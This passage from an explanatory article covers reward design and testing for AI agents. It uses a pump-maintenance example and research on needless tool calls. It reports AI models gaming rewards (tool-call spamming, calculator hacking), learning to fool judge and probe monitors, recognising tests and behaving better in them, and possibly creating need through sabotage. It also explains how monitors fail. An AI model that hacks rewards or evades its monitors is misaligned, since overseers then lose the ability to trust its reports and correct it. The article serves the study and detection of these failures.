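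The absence of deliberate blackouts is also weak evidence, because neither of the best agents had much chance to learn to cause them. The winner raised an alarm when it could not find a sequence of actions to relieve an overload. The runner-up combined fixed rules with a learned estimate of whether an alarm was appropriate. An agent trained directly on the alarm score might behave differently.

Another experiment by Marot and colleagues shows how scoring warnings alone could favour the wrong agent. They gave the same simple alarm rule to an agent that never acted and to one that tried hard to save the grid, and tested both on 24 month-long scenarios. Both agents eventually failed in every scenario. The inactive agent gave a valid alarm in 14 scenarios and the active one in 10. With a better rule, which also predicted what would happen if another line failed, the numbers rose to 21 and 13.

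The inactive agent's blackouts were easier to predict because it did nothing to prevent them. If the organisers had rewarded only valid alarms, they would have favoured the inactive agent. The Brier score has the same weakness, except that here the agent makes the outcome predictable by neglect.

### What a budget does at the pump

The active agent also did worse because the rule wasted alarms on overloads that the agent could fix by itself, so the agent sometimes had none left when it was about to fail. A budget can therefore cause missed alarms if unnecessary ones use it up.

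The same risk would apply to the pump. The 90% detector raises 6.7 alarms per 100 shifts on average, but the number varies, and a limit of 7 calls would be too low in about 36% of 100-shift periods. If the limit is 5, the agent can answer at most about three-quarters of the alarms, and the plant's cost rises from 10,700 to about 18,000.

A limit also doesn't make the agent choose its calls well. Suppose the agent still earns 500 for every call and nothing else, but can make only 7 calls per 100 shifts. It will make all 7, but it has no reason to wait for an alarm from the detector because every call earns the same. If it picks its shifts without regard to the sensors, it will catch 7% of the faults. The plant pays 7,000 for the visits and 37,200 for the missed faults, or 44,200 in total. The limit makes this much better than the 100,000 for constant calling, but it is still worse than having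 no agent, so the designer still has to correct the reward.

The strictest limit is to accept no reports at all. The curl project did this with vulnerability reports throughout July 2026 because the volume had worn out its maintainers. Stenberg writes that they recovered their energy, that no emergency came up and that he would like to do it again, but that nobody yet knows whether attackers benefited. Someone who found a serious flaw on the first day would have had to wait a month to report it.

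### Information needed and risk of silence

Fines, scores and budgets place different demands on the designer, and each can silence an agent in its own way.

| Method | What the designer needs to know | How it can produce silence |
|---|---|---|
| Fine after inspection | How often inspectors expose a needless call, and how often they overlook a real fault | The fine is too high, inspection improves, or the fault is hard to confirm |
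| Brier score | Whether there was a fault in every shift, including quiet ones | The agent reports a low probability to avoid being scored |
| Alarm budget | How many alarms the plant will need and how many people can handle | The agent has used up its budget, or saves it for later |

Scoring every shift is easy in simulation, where the designer knows the pump's true condition. In a working plant, the owner may find out whether the pump was faulty during a shift with no call only if it breaks down, and some faults will stay hidden for weeks. A fine is easier to apply there because it requires information only about the calls, but the designer has to keep measuring q. One way to do this is to have the crew inspect a few pumps that other mechanics have just certified as sound, and to count how often the crew reports them as sound.

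A budget requires no inspection, and it is the only one of the three that directly protects an operator who can handle just a few alarms an hour. But if agents report honest probabilities, the owner can apply the limit after the reports come in. With 200 pumps and a crew that can make five visits per shift, the owner would send the crew to the five pumps with the highest reported probabilities. No agent would have to save up its alarms, and in a shift with many real faults, the owner would at least see that five visits were too few.

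## Judging whether each tool call was needed

A developer whose language model can call tools, such as a web search, could use an outcome reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward neither encourages nor penalizes the search itself, so the model can search, ignore what it finds, answer from memory and still get 1 if the answer is correct.

Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, express the choice as an inequality. If a correct answer earns R and a call costs c, calling pays when

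chance of a correct answer with the call − chance without it > c / R

When c is zero, even a 1-in-10,000 improvement justifies a call. In the pump example, a reward that penalizes missed faults but not visits likewise gives the agent an alarm threshold of 0%.

Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter and rewarded only correct answers. The model's average number of calls per problem rose from 2.2 to 6.8. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the model almost stopped zooming under the same kind of reward. The inequality may explain both results, because running code often helps with competition mathematics, while zooming rarely helped with the questions about pictures.

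Needless calls can also lower accuracy. Zeng and colleagues found that access to a tool lowered average accuracy by 3 to 14 percentage points, depending on the type of model, on school-level problems that models could mostly solve unaided. Part of that drop is probably an artefact of selecting the problems by each model's score without the tool. Some problems were included because of lucky attempts, so a second test without the tool would probably have given lower scores too.

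### A tag that triggered searches

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an irrelevant detail in a question could trigger a tool call. They trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B on 500 factual questions, where web search is useful, and 500 mathematical questions, where Python is useful. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

In each experiment, Yang and colleagues added one tag to every question in one of the two groups. The factual questions got a line naming a web index as their source, the label "REFERENCE", or an instruction about how to format the final answer. None of these tags indicates whether a search is needed. They then gave the trained model mathematics problems with and without the tag. The problems came from DeepMath, the source of the training problems, and from GSM8K, which has easier problems.

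| Tag | Test | Search rate without the tag | Search rate with the tag | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web index | DeepMath | 2.7% | 22.6% | 19.9 |
| Web index | GSM8K | 0.9% | 40.1% | 39.2 |
| Answer format | DeepMath | 1.7% | 23.4% | 21.7 |
| Answer format | GSM8K | 0.0% | 9.5% | 9.5 |
| REFERENCE | DeepMath | 1.8% | 9.5% | 7.7 |
| REFERENCE | GSM8K | 1.2% | 21.3% | 20.1 |

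No mathematics problem had a tag in these training runs, so training never rewarded the model for searching on a mathematics problem. The model had learned to search when a factual question had the tag, and it did the same when a mathematics problem had one.

Tags that suggest code, such as the first line of a Python script, had no comparable effect when Yang and colleagues added them to the mathematical questions. The tag with the largest effect increased Python calls on factual questions by 5.2 points, but it also increased them by 4.1 points in a model trained without tags.

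Yang and colleagues conclude that the shortcut forms only for a tool the model has learned to use well. Over 30 training steps, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. Both started at about the same level, so whether the shortcut forms may depend on how much the model improves during training rather than on its initial ability. Training strengthens whatever accompanies higher reward. On factual questions, searching accompanied higher reward, and the tag was always present.

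The tag's meaning also mattered. When Yang and colleagues put the code tags on the factual questions, needless searches rose by at most 3.5 points. But they compared only two tools, with one training run per condition, so other differences between searching and coding could also have contributed.

The shortcut also depended on how reliably the tag predicted a factual question. With the answer-format tag, searches on DeepMath rose by 11.7 points when 80% of the tagged training questions were factual, but did not rise when 70% were. A developer who knows about such a tag could therefore spread it evenly across factual and non-factual questions, which is easier than changing the reward.

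### A fine for each needless call

To remove the shortcut without having to know about the tag, Yang and colleagues added a judge, a second language model that labels each call necessary or unnecessary. The judge, GPT-5 Nano, counts a call as necessary only if a competent model couldn't answer the question correctly without the tool. Double-checking and trivial sums count as unnecessary. The reward became

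reward = correct − 0.5 × number of unnecessary calls

A correct answer earns 0.5 with one unnecessary call and 0 with two. A wrong answer with no calls also earns 0. The next table gives results for problems with the tag. Its last column gives results for a model trained on questions without tags.

| Tag | Test | Search rate, no judge | Search rate, with judge | Accuracy, no judge | Accuracy, with judge | Accuracy, no tags in training |
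|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web index | DeepMath | 22.6% | 0.0% | 53.4% | 55.2% | 59.0% |
| Web index | GSM8K | 40.1% | 0.2% | 83.0% | 92.8% | 86.8% |
| Answer format | DeepMath | 23.4% | 0.0% | 48.8% | 55.2% | 51.2% |
| Answer format | GSM8K | 9.5% | 0.3% | 81.6% | 91.8% | 89.2% |
| REFERENCE | DeepMath | 9.5% | 0.2% | 56.4% | 58.6% | 57.4% |
| REFERENCE | GSM8K | 21.3% | 0.1% | 86.4% | 92.0% | 89.2% |

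Needless searches almost disappeared, and accuracy rose in all six tests. It was also higher than without tags in five of the six.

None of these test problems called for a search, though, so a model that had stopped searching altogether would do just as well on them. Factual questions would show whether a model fails to search when it needs to, but Yang and colleagues give no results on those for the models trained with the judge. Training with the judge could make a small model search too little, because the judge's standard is what a competent model would need, and a small model may have to look up facts that a larger one remembers.

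### Why necessary calls earn no bonus

Yang and colleagues penalize unnecessary calls but don't reward necessary ones, so that the model has no incentive to make extra calls. The judge's input includes the question, the name of the tool and the text of the call, but not the earlier calls, so a second search for the same fact can look as necessary as the first. If each call judged necessary added 0.5 to the reward, a model could repeat one good search ten times and gain 5, five times the reward for a correct answer.

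Without the bonus, repeated searches receive no reward, although this judge may not penalize them either. To discourage them, a developer has to include the earlier calls in the judge's input.

*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) describes a small bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used a tool. The bonus increased calls on questions the model would otherwise have got wrong, but also on questions it could already answer. A needed call is rewarded even without the bonus, because it makes a correct answer more likely.

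### A flat price for every call

A simpler design applies the same penalty to every call and needs no judge. Zeng and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.05 per call, and −1 for a wrong answer. Across three sets of math problems, the 7B model's average number of calls fell from 5.1 to 1.7, and its average accuracy fell by about one percentage point. On one of those sets, from the difficult AIME 2024 competition, accuracy fell from 40.0% to 35.8%. A larger model made about 60% fewer calls with no loss of average accuracy.

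Even a penalty this small can rule out a long investigation. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly from memory. The table shows how high a given number of calls must raise that chance to be worthwhile.

| Calls | Total price | Chance of a correct answer needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 51% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 57% |
| 10 | 0.50 | 67% |
| 16 | 0.80 | 83% |

If ten calls would raise the chance of a correct answer to 65%, the model earns more reward by guessing. Whether guessing is a mistake depends on what the calls actually cost. A correct answer earns 2 more than a wrong one, so a penalty of 0.05 per call is right if a call costs 2.5% of what a correct answer is worth. If a correct answer is worth $1 and a search costs one cent, the penalty should be 0.02, and 0.05 would discourage useful searches. In the pump example, the flat penalty of 1,000 per visit works because it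 matches the true cost of a visit, and the penalty for a missed fault is also accurate.

The training method can make a small penalty on tool calls more effective than this calculation suggests. It compares attempts at the same question, so when all of them are correct, even a tiny penalty pushes the model strongly towards fewer calls, just as a tiny bonus would push it towards more zooming. This effect is mostly desirable, because it is strongest on questions the model can already answer with fewer calls.

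### Charging for calls when the answer is wrong

If a developer also penalizes tool calls when the answer is wrong, the same comparison teaches the model to stop looking things up on hard questions, where it most needs help. When all attempts at such a question fail, those with the fewest calls get the highest reward.

In *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) saw a related problem when they added a reward for efficiency to the reward for correctness. The model increased its total reward by making fewer calls, without answering correctly. They multiplied the two rewards instead, so a wrong answer gets no reward, however few calls the model made.

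*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports both kinds of failure in a 4-billion-parameter search agent. When only correctness earned reward, the agent sent many more queries than it needed, often near-repeats, and its accuracy didn't improve. Verma calls this tool-call spamming and attributes it to the lack of a penalty for calls. The evidence for that cause is incomplete, because the run also left out several other reward terms. Verma started another run that removed only the penalty, but paused it at about step 250, before it gave a clear result.

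Adding separate terms for good behaviour led to the other failure. Verma's reward was the sum of terms for correctness, support from retrieved text, and avoiding extra, repeated or malformed calls. By step 1,000, the agent sent only about one query per question. Its training score had risen to about 0.50, but its accuracy on separate test questions had dropped from 26.8% to 19.9%. Verma then multiplied the behaviour terms by a factor that is 0 for a wrong answer and 0.73 for a completely correct one, and reports that this stopped the reward hacking.

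Under these multiplied rewards, a wrong answer earns the same whether the agent made twenty searches or none, so the agent has no reason to stop spamming searches on questions it can't answer.

### Efficiency rewards and caps

Wang and colleagues give the full reward to the correct answer that used the fewest calls. If n is the lowest number of calls in any correct attempt at the question so far, and m is the number in the current attempt, a correct answer earns

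sin(πm / (m + n))

when n is at least 1. With n = 1, one call earns 1, two earn 0.87 and four earn 0.59. A similar formula applies when n is 0. Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler version that reduces the reward for each extra call without using n.

| Model and version | Calls before | Calls after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, without n | 3.28 | 1.04 | 44.9% | 44.6% |
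| 3B, without n | 1.74 | 1.01 | 40.3% | 35.5% |
| 3B, with n | 1.43 | 1.01 | 40.4% | 44.4% |

These results come from one set of factual questions. The smaller model lost almost five points under the simpler version, perhaps because it stores less knowledge and more of its searches were necessary. It did better when the reward accounted for each question, although the two versions also used different training methods. Wang and colleagues also changed the prompt to tell the model to search only when necessary, so the reward may not explain the whole drop in calls.

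*AdaTIR* (2026), which proposes a tool-call penalty that depends on a question's difficulty, criticises this method for a 14.2% loss of accuracy. That figure matches the relative fall from 23.3% to 20.0% in Wang and colleagues' own results on AIME 2024. The test has 30 problems, so the loss probably represents a single problem. The 6.6-point gain that *AdaTIR* reports for its own method is equivalent to about two problems.

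The reference number n can also be misleading. *CARE-PO* (2026) points out that it drifts as the model changes. One lucky guess sets n to 0, and from then on a careful answer that used two searches earns only about 0.71.

A cap on calls avoids these calculations, but *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that a small fixed cap can cut off work that needs several steps. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) instead deducts reward only when the number of calls exceeds 1.5 times the number in a known solution, so a task with a four-call solution allows six calls without a deduction. This requires a reference solution, which a developer may have for practice tasks but not for users' questions.

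In *ASTRA* (2026), rewarding the model only for completing as many parts of a task as possible made the number of steps grow sharply until training collapsed. Rewarding only the share of calls that were useful made the model call tools much less. Training remained stable when the reward combined both measures.

*Act Wisely* (Yan et al., 2026) separates two training aims, so that the agent learns to solve the task before it learns to do without tools. The paper reports far fewer tool calls and higher accuracy.

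### Comparing attempts with and without the tool

A developer can also measure directly whether a question needs tools. *ToolVision* (2026) describes a method that runs the model on each question with and without tools before reinforcement learning begins. During training, successful tool use earns extra reward only on questions where tools helped in this comparison. On all questions, the method penalises calls above a limit. *LightSearcher* (2025) similarly deducts reward for extra searches only on questions the model can answer without searching.

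This measures what the model itself needs, while Yang and colleagues' judge considers what a competent model would need. But the comparison covers a whole question, so when the model makes several calls, it can't show which ones were useful. It also becomes outdated as the model learns. A question that needed a search before training may not need one afterwards, and the model would still earn extra reward for searching.

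In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) reduce tool calls without retraining the model. They found that prompts discouraging needless calls also suppressed necessary ones, so they instead used a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. The probe reduced calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%, while the best prompting method with similar accuracy reduced calls by only 4.2%.

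### What the judge's mistakes cost

Yang and colleagues don't report how often their judge is wrong, but we can calculate how much its mistakes would matter. Suppose a call raises the chance of a correct answer by d, and the judge labels it unnecessary with probability u. The call pays when

d > 0.5u

A needless call doesn't raise the chance of a correct answer (its d is zero), so making one lowers the model's expected reward even if the judge misses most such calls. The judge's mistakes matter more for useful calls. If it wrongly marks one useful call in five as needless, a call has to raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points to be worthwhile, and a task that needs four calls loses an average of 0.4 in reward. A developer should therefore choose a judge that rarely marks useful calls as needless, even if it misses many needless ones.

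The penalty for unnecessary tool calls also applies when the answer is wrong. If all attempts at a hard question fail, those with a reasonable search that the judge marked as unnecessary get the lowest reward, so the model learns not to search on similar questions.

In the pump example, a judge could assess each call on what the agent knew at the time, unlike a fine based on what the crew finds. A judge that approves every call made when the probability of a fault is above 5% would approve all the calls that follow an alarm from the 90% detector, even though the crew finds no fault on 73% of them. A judge that considers only whether the pump was faulty would reject those 73%.

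The judge also has to evaluate every tool call made in training. Yang and colleagues trained for 30 steps, with 64 questions per step and eight attempts per question, for a total of 15,360 attempts. A small judge can handle that, but a long training run with many calls per attempt could need millions of judgments.

### Learning to fool the judge

An agent might also learn to make its calls look necessary. Yang and colleagues' judge limits this, because the agent can't change the question and the judge is instructed not to rely on whether a call looks reasonable in itself. But the agent writes the text of each call, and could learn wording that makes an easy question seem to need a tool.

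Wong, Engels and Nanda studied this kind of evasion, though not with tool calls, in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026). They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on tasks with known loopholes and reduced its reward whenever a monitor (a judge model or a probe) detected cheating. In most runs of their main task, a coding test, the model still learned to cheat, partly by changing its answers in ways that made the monitor less accurate.

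Wong and colleagues found that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it would work. They simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time and made mistakes at random. These worked as well as or better than real monitors with the same or higher accuracy. A model can learn which answers a real monitor tends to misjudge and exploit those mistakes, which it can't do when the mistakes are random. A developer who tests a necessity judge only on calls from before training could therefore overestimate how well it will work.

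More capable judges tended to be harder to fool. But when a model had learned to fool one judge, three other judges it had never trained against also became much less accurate, so a second judge may share the weaknesses of the first.

Small or infrequent penalties didn't stop the cheating. Larger ones suppressed more of it but increased the model's incentive to evade the monitor. With the heaviest penalties, some runs ended with a model that gave only wrong answers. Dropping suspicious attempts from training, instead of penalising them, stopped the model from shifting its internal activity to evade a probe, but it didn't help with judges.

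Needless searches are probably easier to suppress than the cheating in the coding test. That cheating earned the reward for a correct solution, so the model gained a lot by fooling the monitor. A needless search earns nothing, and the model can avoid the penalty by not searching. A bonus for necessary calls would make needless searches harder to suppress, because the model could then gain by persuading the judge that they were necessary.

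Wong and colleagues recommend setting monitors to catch as much cheating as possible, even if they raise more false alarms. For tool calls, that setting would penalise more searches that were useful, increasing the risk that the model stops searching. Wong and colleagues trained the coding model for 400 steps, while Yang and colleagues' experiment ran for 30, which may have been too few for a model to learn to fool the judge.

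## Testing an agent for false triggering before and after release

An agent can learn to fool a judge, so a designer also needs tests that don't rely on one. The simplest tests run the agent on pumps whose true condition the designer knows, with the agent's learning switched off so that the tests don't change its behaviour. The examples below assume the detector that catches 90% of faults and raises a false alarm in 5% of shifts without a fault.

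### Sound pumps

The first test is to run the agent on pumps known to be sound and count its calls. An agent that follows the detector should call in about 50 of 1,000 shifts, give or take 14 by chance. If it calls in 90, the designer should check what the detector showed each time. Extra alarms mean the detector is worse than expected, while extra calls in shifts without an alarm mean the agent is calling without evidence.

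The readings must contain their usual noise, because an agent that calls when the evidence is weak may make no false calls when the readings are clean. Shifts without a fault should also be mixed with faulty ones at the normal rate. Otherwise, an agent that remembers earlier shifts could become less inclined to call after hundreds without a fault, and the test would not show how it behaves in ordinary operation.

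Language models can often tell a test from real use. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of standard tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than with users.

A question that a model can answer without its tools is the equivalent of a sound pump. Asking each question with and without an irrelevant cue, as Yang and colleagues did, also shows whether the cue triggers needless tool calls.

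### How many calls should find a fault

Next, the designer runs the agent on an ordinary mix of sound and faulty pumps and compares its call rate with the known fault rate. With faults in 2% of shifts, an agent that follows the detector makes 6.7 calls per 100 shifts, more than three times the number of faults. The crew finds a fault on only 1.8 of those calls, or 27%.

That share depends heavily on how common faults are, even if the agent and the detector stay the same.

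| Shifts with a fault | Calls per 100 shifts | Share of calls that find a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.4 | 8% |
| 2% | 6.7 | 27% |
| 10% | 13.5 | 67% |

If a plant buys better pumps, the share of justified calls could drop from 27% to 8% without any change in the agent's behaviour. All three shares are above the plant's 5% threshold, so the agent is right to call in each case. A low share therefore doesn't by itself show reward hacking, and a high share doesn't rule it out, because an agent that breaks the pump before every call has a share of 100%.

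The designer learns more from the evidence behind each call than from the share of calls that find a fault. Suppose one agent follows a worse detector, with a false-alarm rate of 7%, and another follows the usual detector but adds two calls per 100 shifts when the detector is quiet. About 21% of each agent's calls find a fault. The first agent calls only when the chance of a fault is about 21%, but the second makes its extra calls when the chance is 0.2%, far below the plant's threshold.

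The designer therefore counts the calls the agent made when the probability of a fault was below 5%. This requires reliable probabilities, which the designer can check by confirming that about 27% of the shifts rated at 27% had a fault. If the agent made many calls below 5%, and these become rarer when the designer retrains it with a smaller reward per call, reward hacking is the likely explanation.

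### Planted faults

An agent that never calls would pass the test on sound pumps, so the designer must also plant real faults and count how many the agent reports. Waiting for 100 natural faults would take about 5,000 shifts. Of 100 planted faults, an agent that follows the detector should report about 90, and fewer than 84 would be a bad result. If the detector raised an alarm for a fault that the agent didn't report, the sensor didn't cause the miss.

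The planted faults should include some that the reward discourages the agent from reporting. If the designer penalizes unconfirmed calls, some faults should be intermittent. If the agent has an alarm budget, some should appear after it has used up the budget. A slowly growing fault tests whether the agent delays reporting to earn a larger repair reward.

Testing on faults that the designer already has in mind can give too favourable a result. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a similar check on a monitor that looks for misbehaviour by coding agents. The monitor caught 100% and 99.1% of the examples in two sets of sabotage cases. It caught 97.6% of 21 real transcripts that staff had rated as serious, and 69% of 63 borderline ones.

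OpenAI then removed the description of each kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, to imitate a kind that nobody had foreseen. The monitor still gave 95% of the serious cases at least a medium rating, but it rated fewer than half of them as serious, and human reviewers mainly read the cases rated serious. At the pump, the designer should keep some types of fault out of training and plant those as well.

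### Fault rates with and without the agent

None of these tests can detect created need, because the designer decides which pumps are faulty. To detect it, the designer has to assign agents at random to some of a group of similar pumps, let faults arise by themselves, and compare the fault rates of pumps with and without an agent. The count must include faults that the crew repaired in time. A rate of 4 faults per 100 shifts with the agent and 2 without would suggest that the agent is causing faults.

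About 1,100 shifts in each group give an 80% chance of detecting a doubling like that. Detecting a rise from 2% to 2.2% takes about 80,000 per group, so an agent that damages a pump only occasionally could go unnoticed for a long time. The comparison is much easier in simulation, because the designer can run the same pump with the same random wear twice, once with the agent and once without. The agent's actions must then have caused any extra fault in the run with the agent.

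That still doesn't prove sabotage. If 1% of visits end in a mistake that breaks the pump, an agent that calls the crew every shift raises the fault rate from 2% to about 3% without touching the controls. A third group, in which the agent can still call the crew but a fixed program sets the pump's speed, separates these explanations. If the extra faults disappear, the agent's control of the speed was causing them, and if they remain, the visits are the more likely cause.

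### Reward and true cost

During all these tests, and throughout training, the designer should log the plant's true costs separately from the reward. Suppose the agent earns 500 per call and begins to call in a tenth of the quiet shifts as well as after every alarm. Its reward per 100 shifts rises from 3,350 to about 8,000, but the plant's cost rises from 10,700 to about 19,600. A designer who plots only the reward would mistake this for progress.

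*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) automated this comparison. Its main detector learns the usual ratio between the reward and a measure of the true objective, then flags episodes (single attempts at a task) that deviate from it. Five other detectors check for signs such as unusual sequences of actions or impossible scores. Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes from simulated tasks, including video games and robot control, and judged 21.3% to be reward hacking.

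Of the episodes that the combined system flagged, 78.4% were hacking (its precision). It caught 81.7% of all hacking episodes (its recall). At those rates, the whole labelled set would produce about 375 correct flags, 103 false flags and 84 missed cases.

The detector's precision would be much lower where hacking is rare, for the same reason that most alarms at the pump are false. If 1% of episodes involved hacking and the detector's error rates stayed the same, about 12% of its flags would be correct.

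Shihab and colleagues warn that detection will probably be harder in real systems, partly because agents may learn to evade the detectors. Their method also needs a clear true objective, which the pump has but a chatbot often doesn't. Their claim to beat other methods is less certain than their main figures. They write that the 2,156 labelled episodes they used to train one rival method contained no hacking, but by their own count a fifth of them did.

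*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that hacking usually appeared partway through training, and in two-thirds of cases gradually. It lists six language-model training runs with known biases in the reward, such as a preference for self-praise. Hacking began between step 68 and step 478, depending on the run. One test early in training would have missed most of these cases, so the designer should repeat the tests at regular intervals.

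When nobody can measure the true objective directly, a language model can check the agent's transcripts for signs of hacking instead. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six off-the-shelf models on 5,021 examples. The best model scored a hacking example as more suspicious than a clean one about 96% of the time. Individual models wrongly flagged between 2.2% and 35.3% of the clean examples.

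The four strongest models with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on long transcripts of agents using tools than on the other transcripts. The share of hacks they caught was also about 25 to 28 percentage points lower. The tool-use transcripts differed from the rest in several ways, so tool use may not be the reason, but a developer should test a detector on the kind of transcript it will be used on.

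Even the lowest false-alarm rate, 2.2%, is high for a rare behaviour. A detector with that rate would wrongly flag about 2,200 of 100,000 chatbot replies. GPT-5.4's rate of calculator hacking, or using its browser for arithmetic while appearing to search, was about 35 per 100,000. So a developer would need to check every flagged reply again, more carefully.

### Searching for the mistake in advance

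All of these methods work only after an agent misbehaves. An older approach searches for the reward's mistakes before anyone deploys an agent. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents ReQueST, a method for rewards learned from a person's labels. ReQueST first builds a model of how the environment responds to actions. It then uses the model to construct imagined behaviour that the learned reward scores as highly as possible, and asks the person to label that behaviour. If the person labels it bad, ReQueST has found a way to hack the reward, and the new label helps to correct the reward.

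ReQueST also shows the person behaviour that scores very low, is unlike earlier examples, or gets conflicting scores from several versions of the learned reward. In a simple navigation task, the rewards trained without imagined behaviour had no training examples of a trap far from the starting point. Agents using those rewards failed 75% of the time when they started near the trap, while agents trained with ReQueST never entered it.

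Reddy and colleagues designed that task so that ordinary exploration would miss the trap. They also simulated the users with programs that always gave the right label, whereas a real person could misjudge a strange imagined scene.

For the pump, a designer could search a simulator for the shifts that earn the most reward. With a reward of 500 per call, the search would quickly find constant calling. It would find sabotage only if the simulator included the damage from running the pump too hard.

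### Replaying past conversations

Language-model developers can't plant a fault in every conversation their users might have. Williams and colleagues therefore replay old conversations with a new model before its release, a method they call deployment simulation:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
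3. Run an automated audit that searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Use a grading model to count the known kinds, which gives a forecast of how often each will occur.

After the release, they repeat the counts on real conversations to check the forecast. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of behaviour.

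The audit would have surfaced calculator hacking, which a training bug had rewarded, before the release of GPT-5.1. This retrospective result covers only one fairly common behaviour, so it gives little evidence of how many rarer ones the audit would miss. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one case in 200,000 messages.

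Forecasting how often calculator hacking would occur was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate of 11.0 would have been a better forecast, too low by a factor of about three.

To find out why such errors occur, Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. The model and the conversations were the same, so any difference from the real rate had to come from the replay or from chance. They also compared replays of older and newer conversations, which shows how much changes in users' requests matter.

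The largest errors came mostly from the replay, and the researchers believe the calculator hacking error did too. With a perfect replay, the largest error for any of the 20 behaviours would have been about 2.5-fold. They think the main cause was probably that the replay generated replies with different software from the system that serves users, a problem they say they have since fixed. Tool use is also hard to replay, because a web page may have changed since the original conversation. Calculator hacking depends on the browser, so either difference could have hidden it, but they don't identify the exact cause.

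Most forecasts were much closer, with a median error of 1.5-fold. When a behaviour's rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. Over all 20 behaviours, though, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no more accurate on average than assuming that nothing would change. The researchers finalised these forecasts after the release, because they had improved the simulation in the meantime, but before looking at the outcomes.

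OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a smaller median replay error of 1.2-fold, for disallowed content such as harassment. It also says that OpenAI couldn't fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5, because the simulation had changed too much since then. A developer who wants to check how reliable forecasts are has to keep a copy of the old measuring procedure.

The designer can replay old sensor logs from the pump and see when a new agent would have called. This tests for false reports and, if the logs record the faults, for failures to report them. It can't show whether the agent would create the need for a call, because the recorded pump doesn't respond to the new agent's choices.

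### What to watch in operation

After release, the owner should keep measuring the same things. The table shows what to expect from 200 pumps over 100 shifts if every agent follows the 90% detector. The warning levels allow for chance variation, assuming the pumps fail independently, but a shared cause, such as a dip in the power supply, can produce larger swings.

| Measure | Expected | Warning level | Possible problem |
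|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 1,340 | Above 1,410 | False reports or a worse sensor |
| Calls while the detector is quiet | 0 | Any repeated pattern | False reports |
| All faults, including repaired ones | 400 | Above 440 | Created need, crew mistakes or ageing pumps |
| Breakdowns without a call | 40 | Above 53 | Silence or a worse sensor |
| Total cost | 2.14 million | Above 2.4 million | Any of these |

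The owner should leave a few randomly chosen pumps without an agent, to tell whether need is rising because the pumps are ageing or because the agent is creating it. The owner also needs to occasionally inspect pumps that nobody has reported, to find hidden faults.

Developers can monitor every tool call an agent makes. In September 2026, OpenAI said that it had added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all tool use in the public release of GPT-6 Astra, and that this required significant computing power.

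### When to withdraw the reward

Changing the reward has no effect on an agent that has stopped learning, so an owner who finds false triggering should first take the decision away from the agent and send the crew whenever the detector raises an alarm. This fixed rule costs 10,700 per 100 shifts. An agent that costs clearly more than that over a long period isn't worth using, even if nobody can explain the extra cost. If it costs more than 40,000, the plant would be better off never calling the crew. If the agent also controls the pump's speed, the owner should take away that control too. An agent that still learns in operation must stop learning at once, or further learning will keep reinforcing the behaviour.

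The designer should stop rewarding calls if needless calls become rarer when the reward is smaller, or if faults become rarer when the agent loses control of the pump. The designer does not need to prove that the agent meant to cheat. Setting the limits before release makes it harder to explain away a bad result later.

The designer should also check that the reward penalizes missed faults, so that the agent doesn't stop reporting faults when it is no longer rewarded for calling. The designer should then retrain the agent and repeat all the tests. The agent can return to service if it rarely calls when the detector isn't signaling a fault and still reports about 90 of 100 planted faults.
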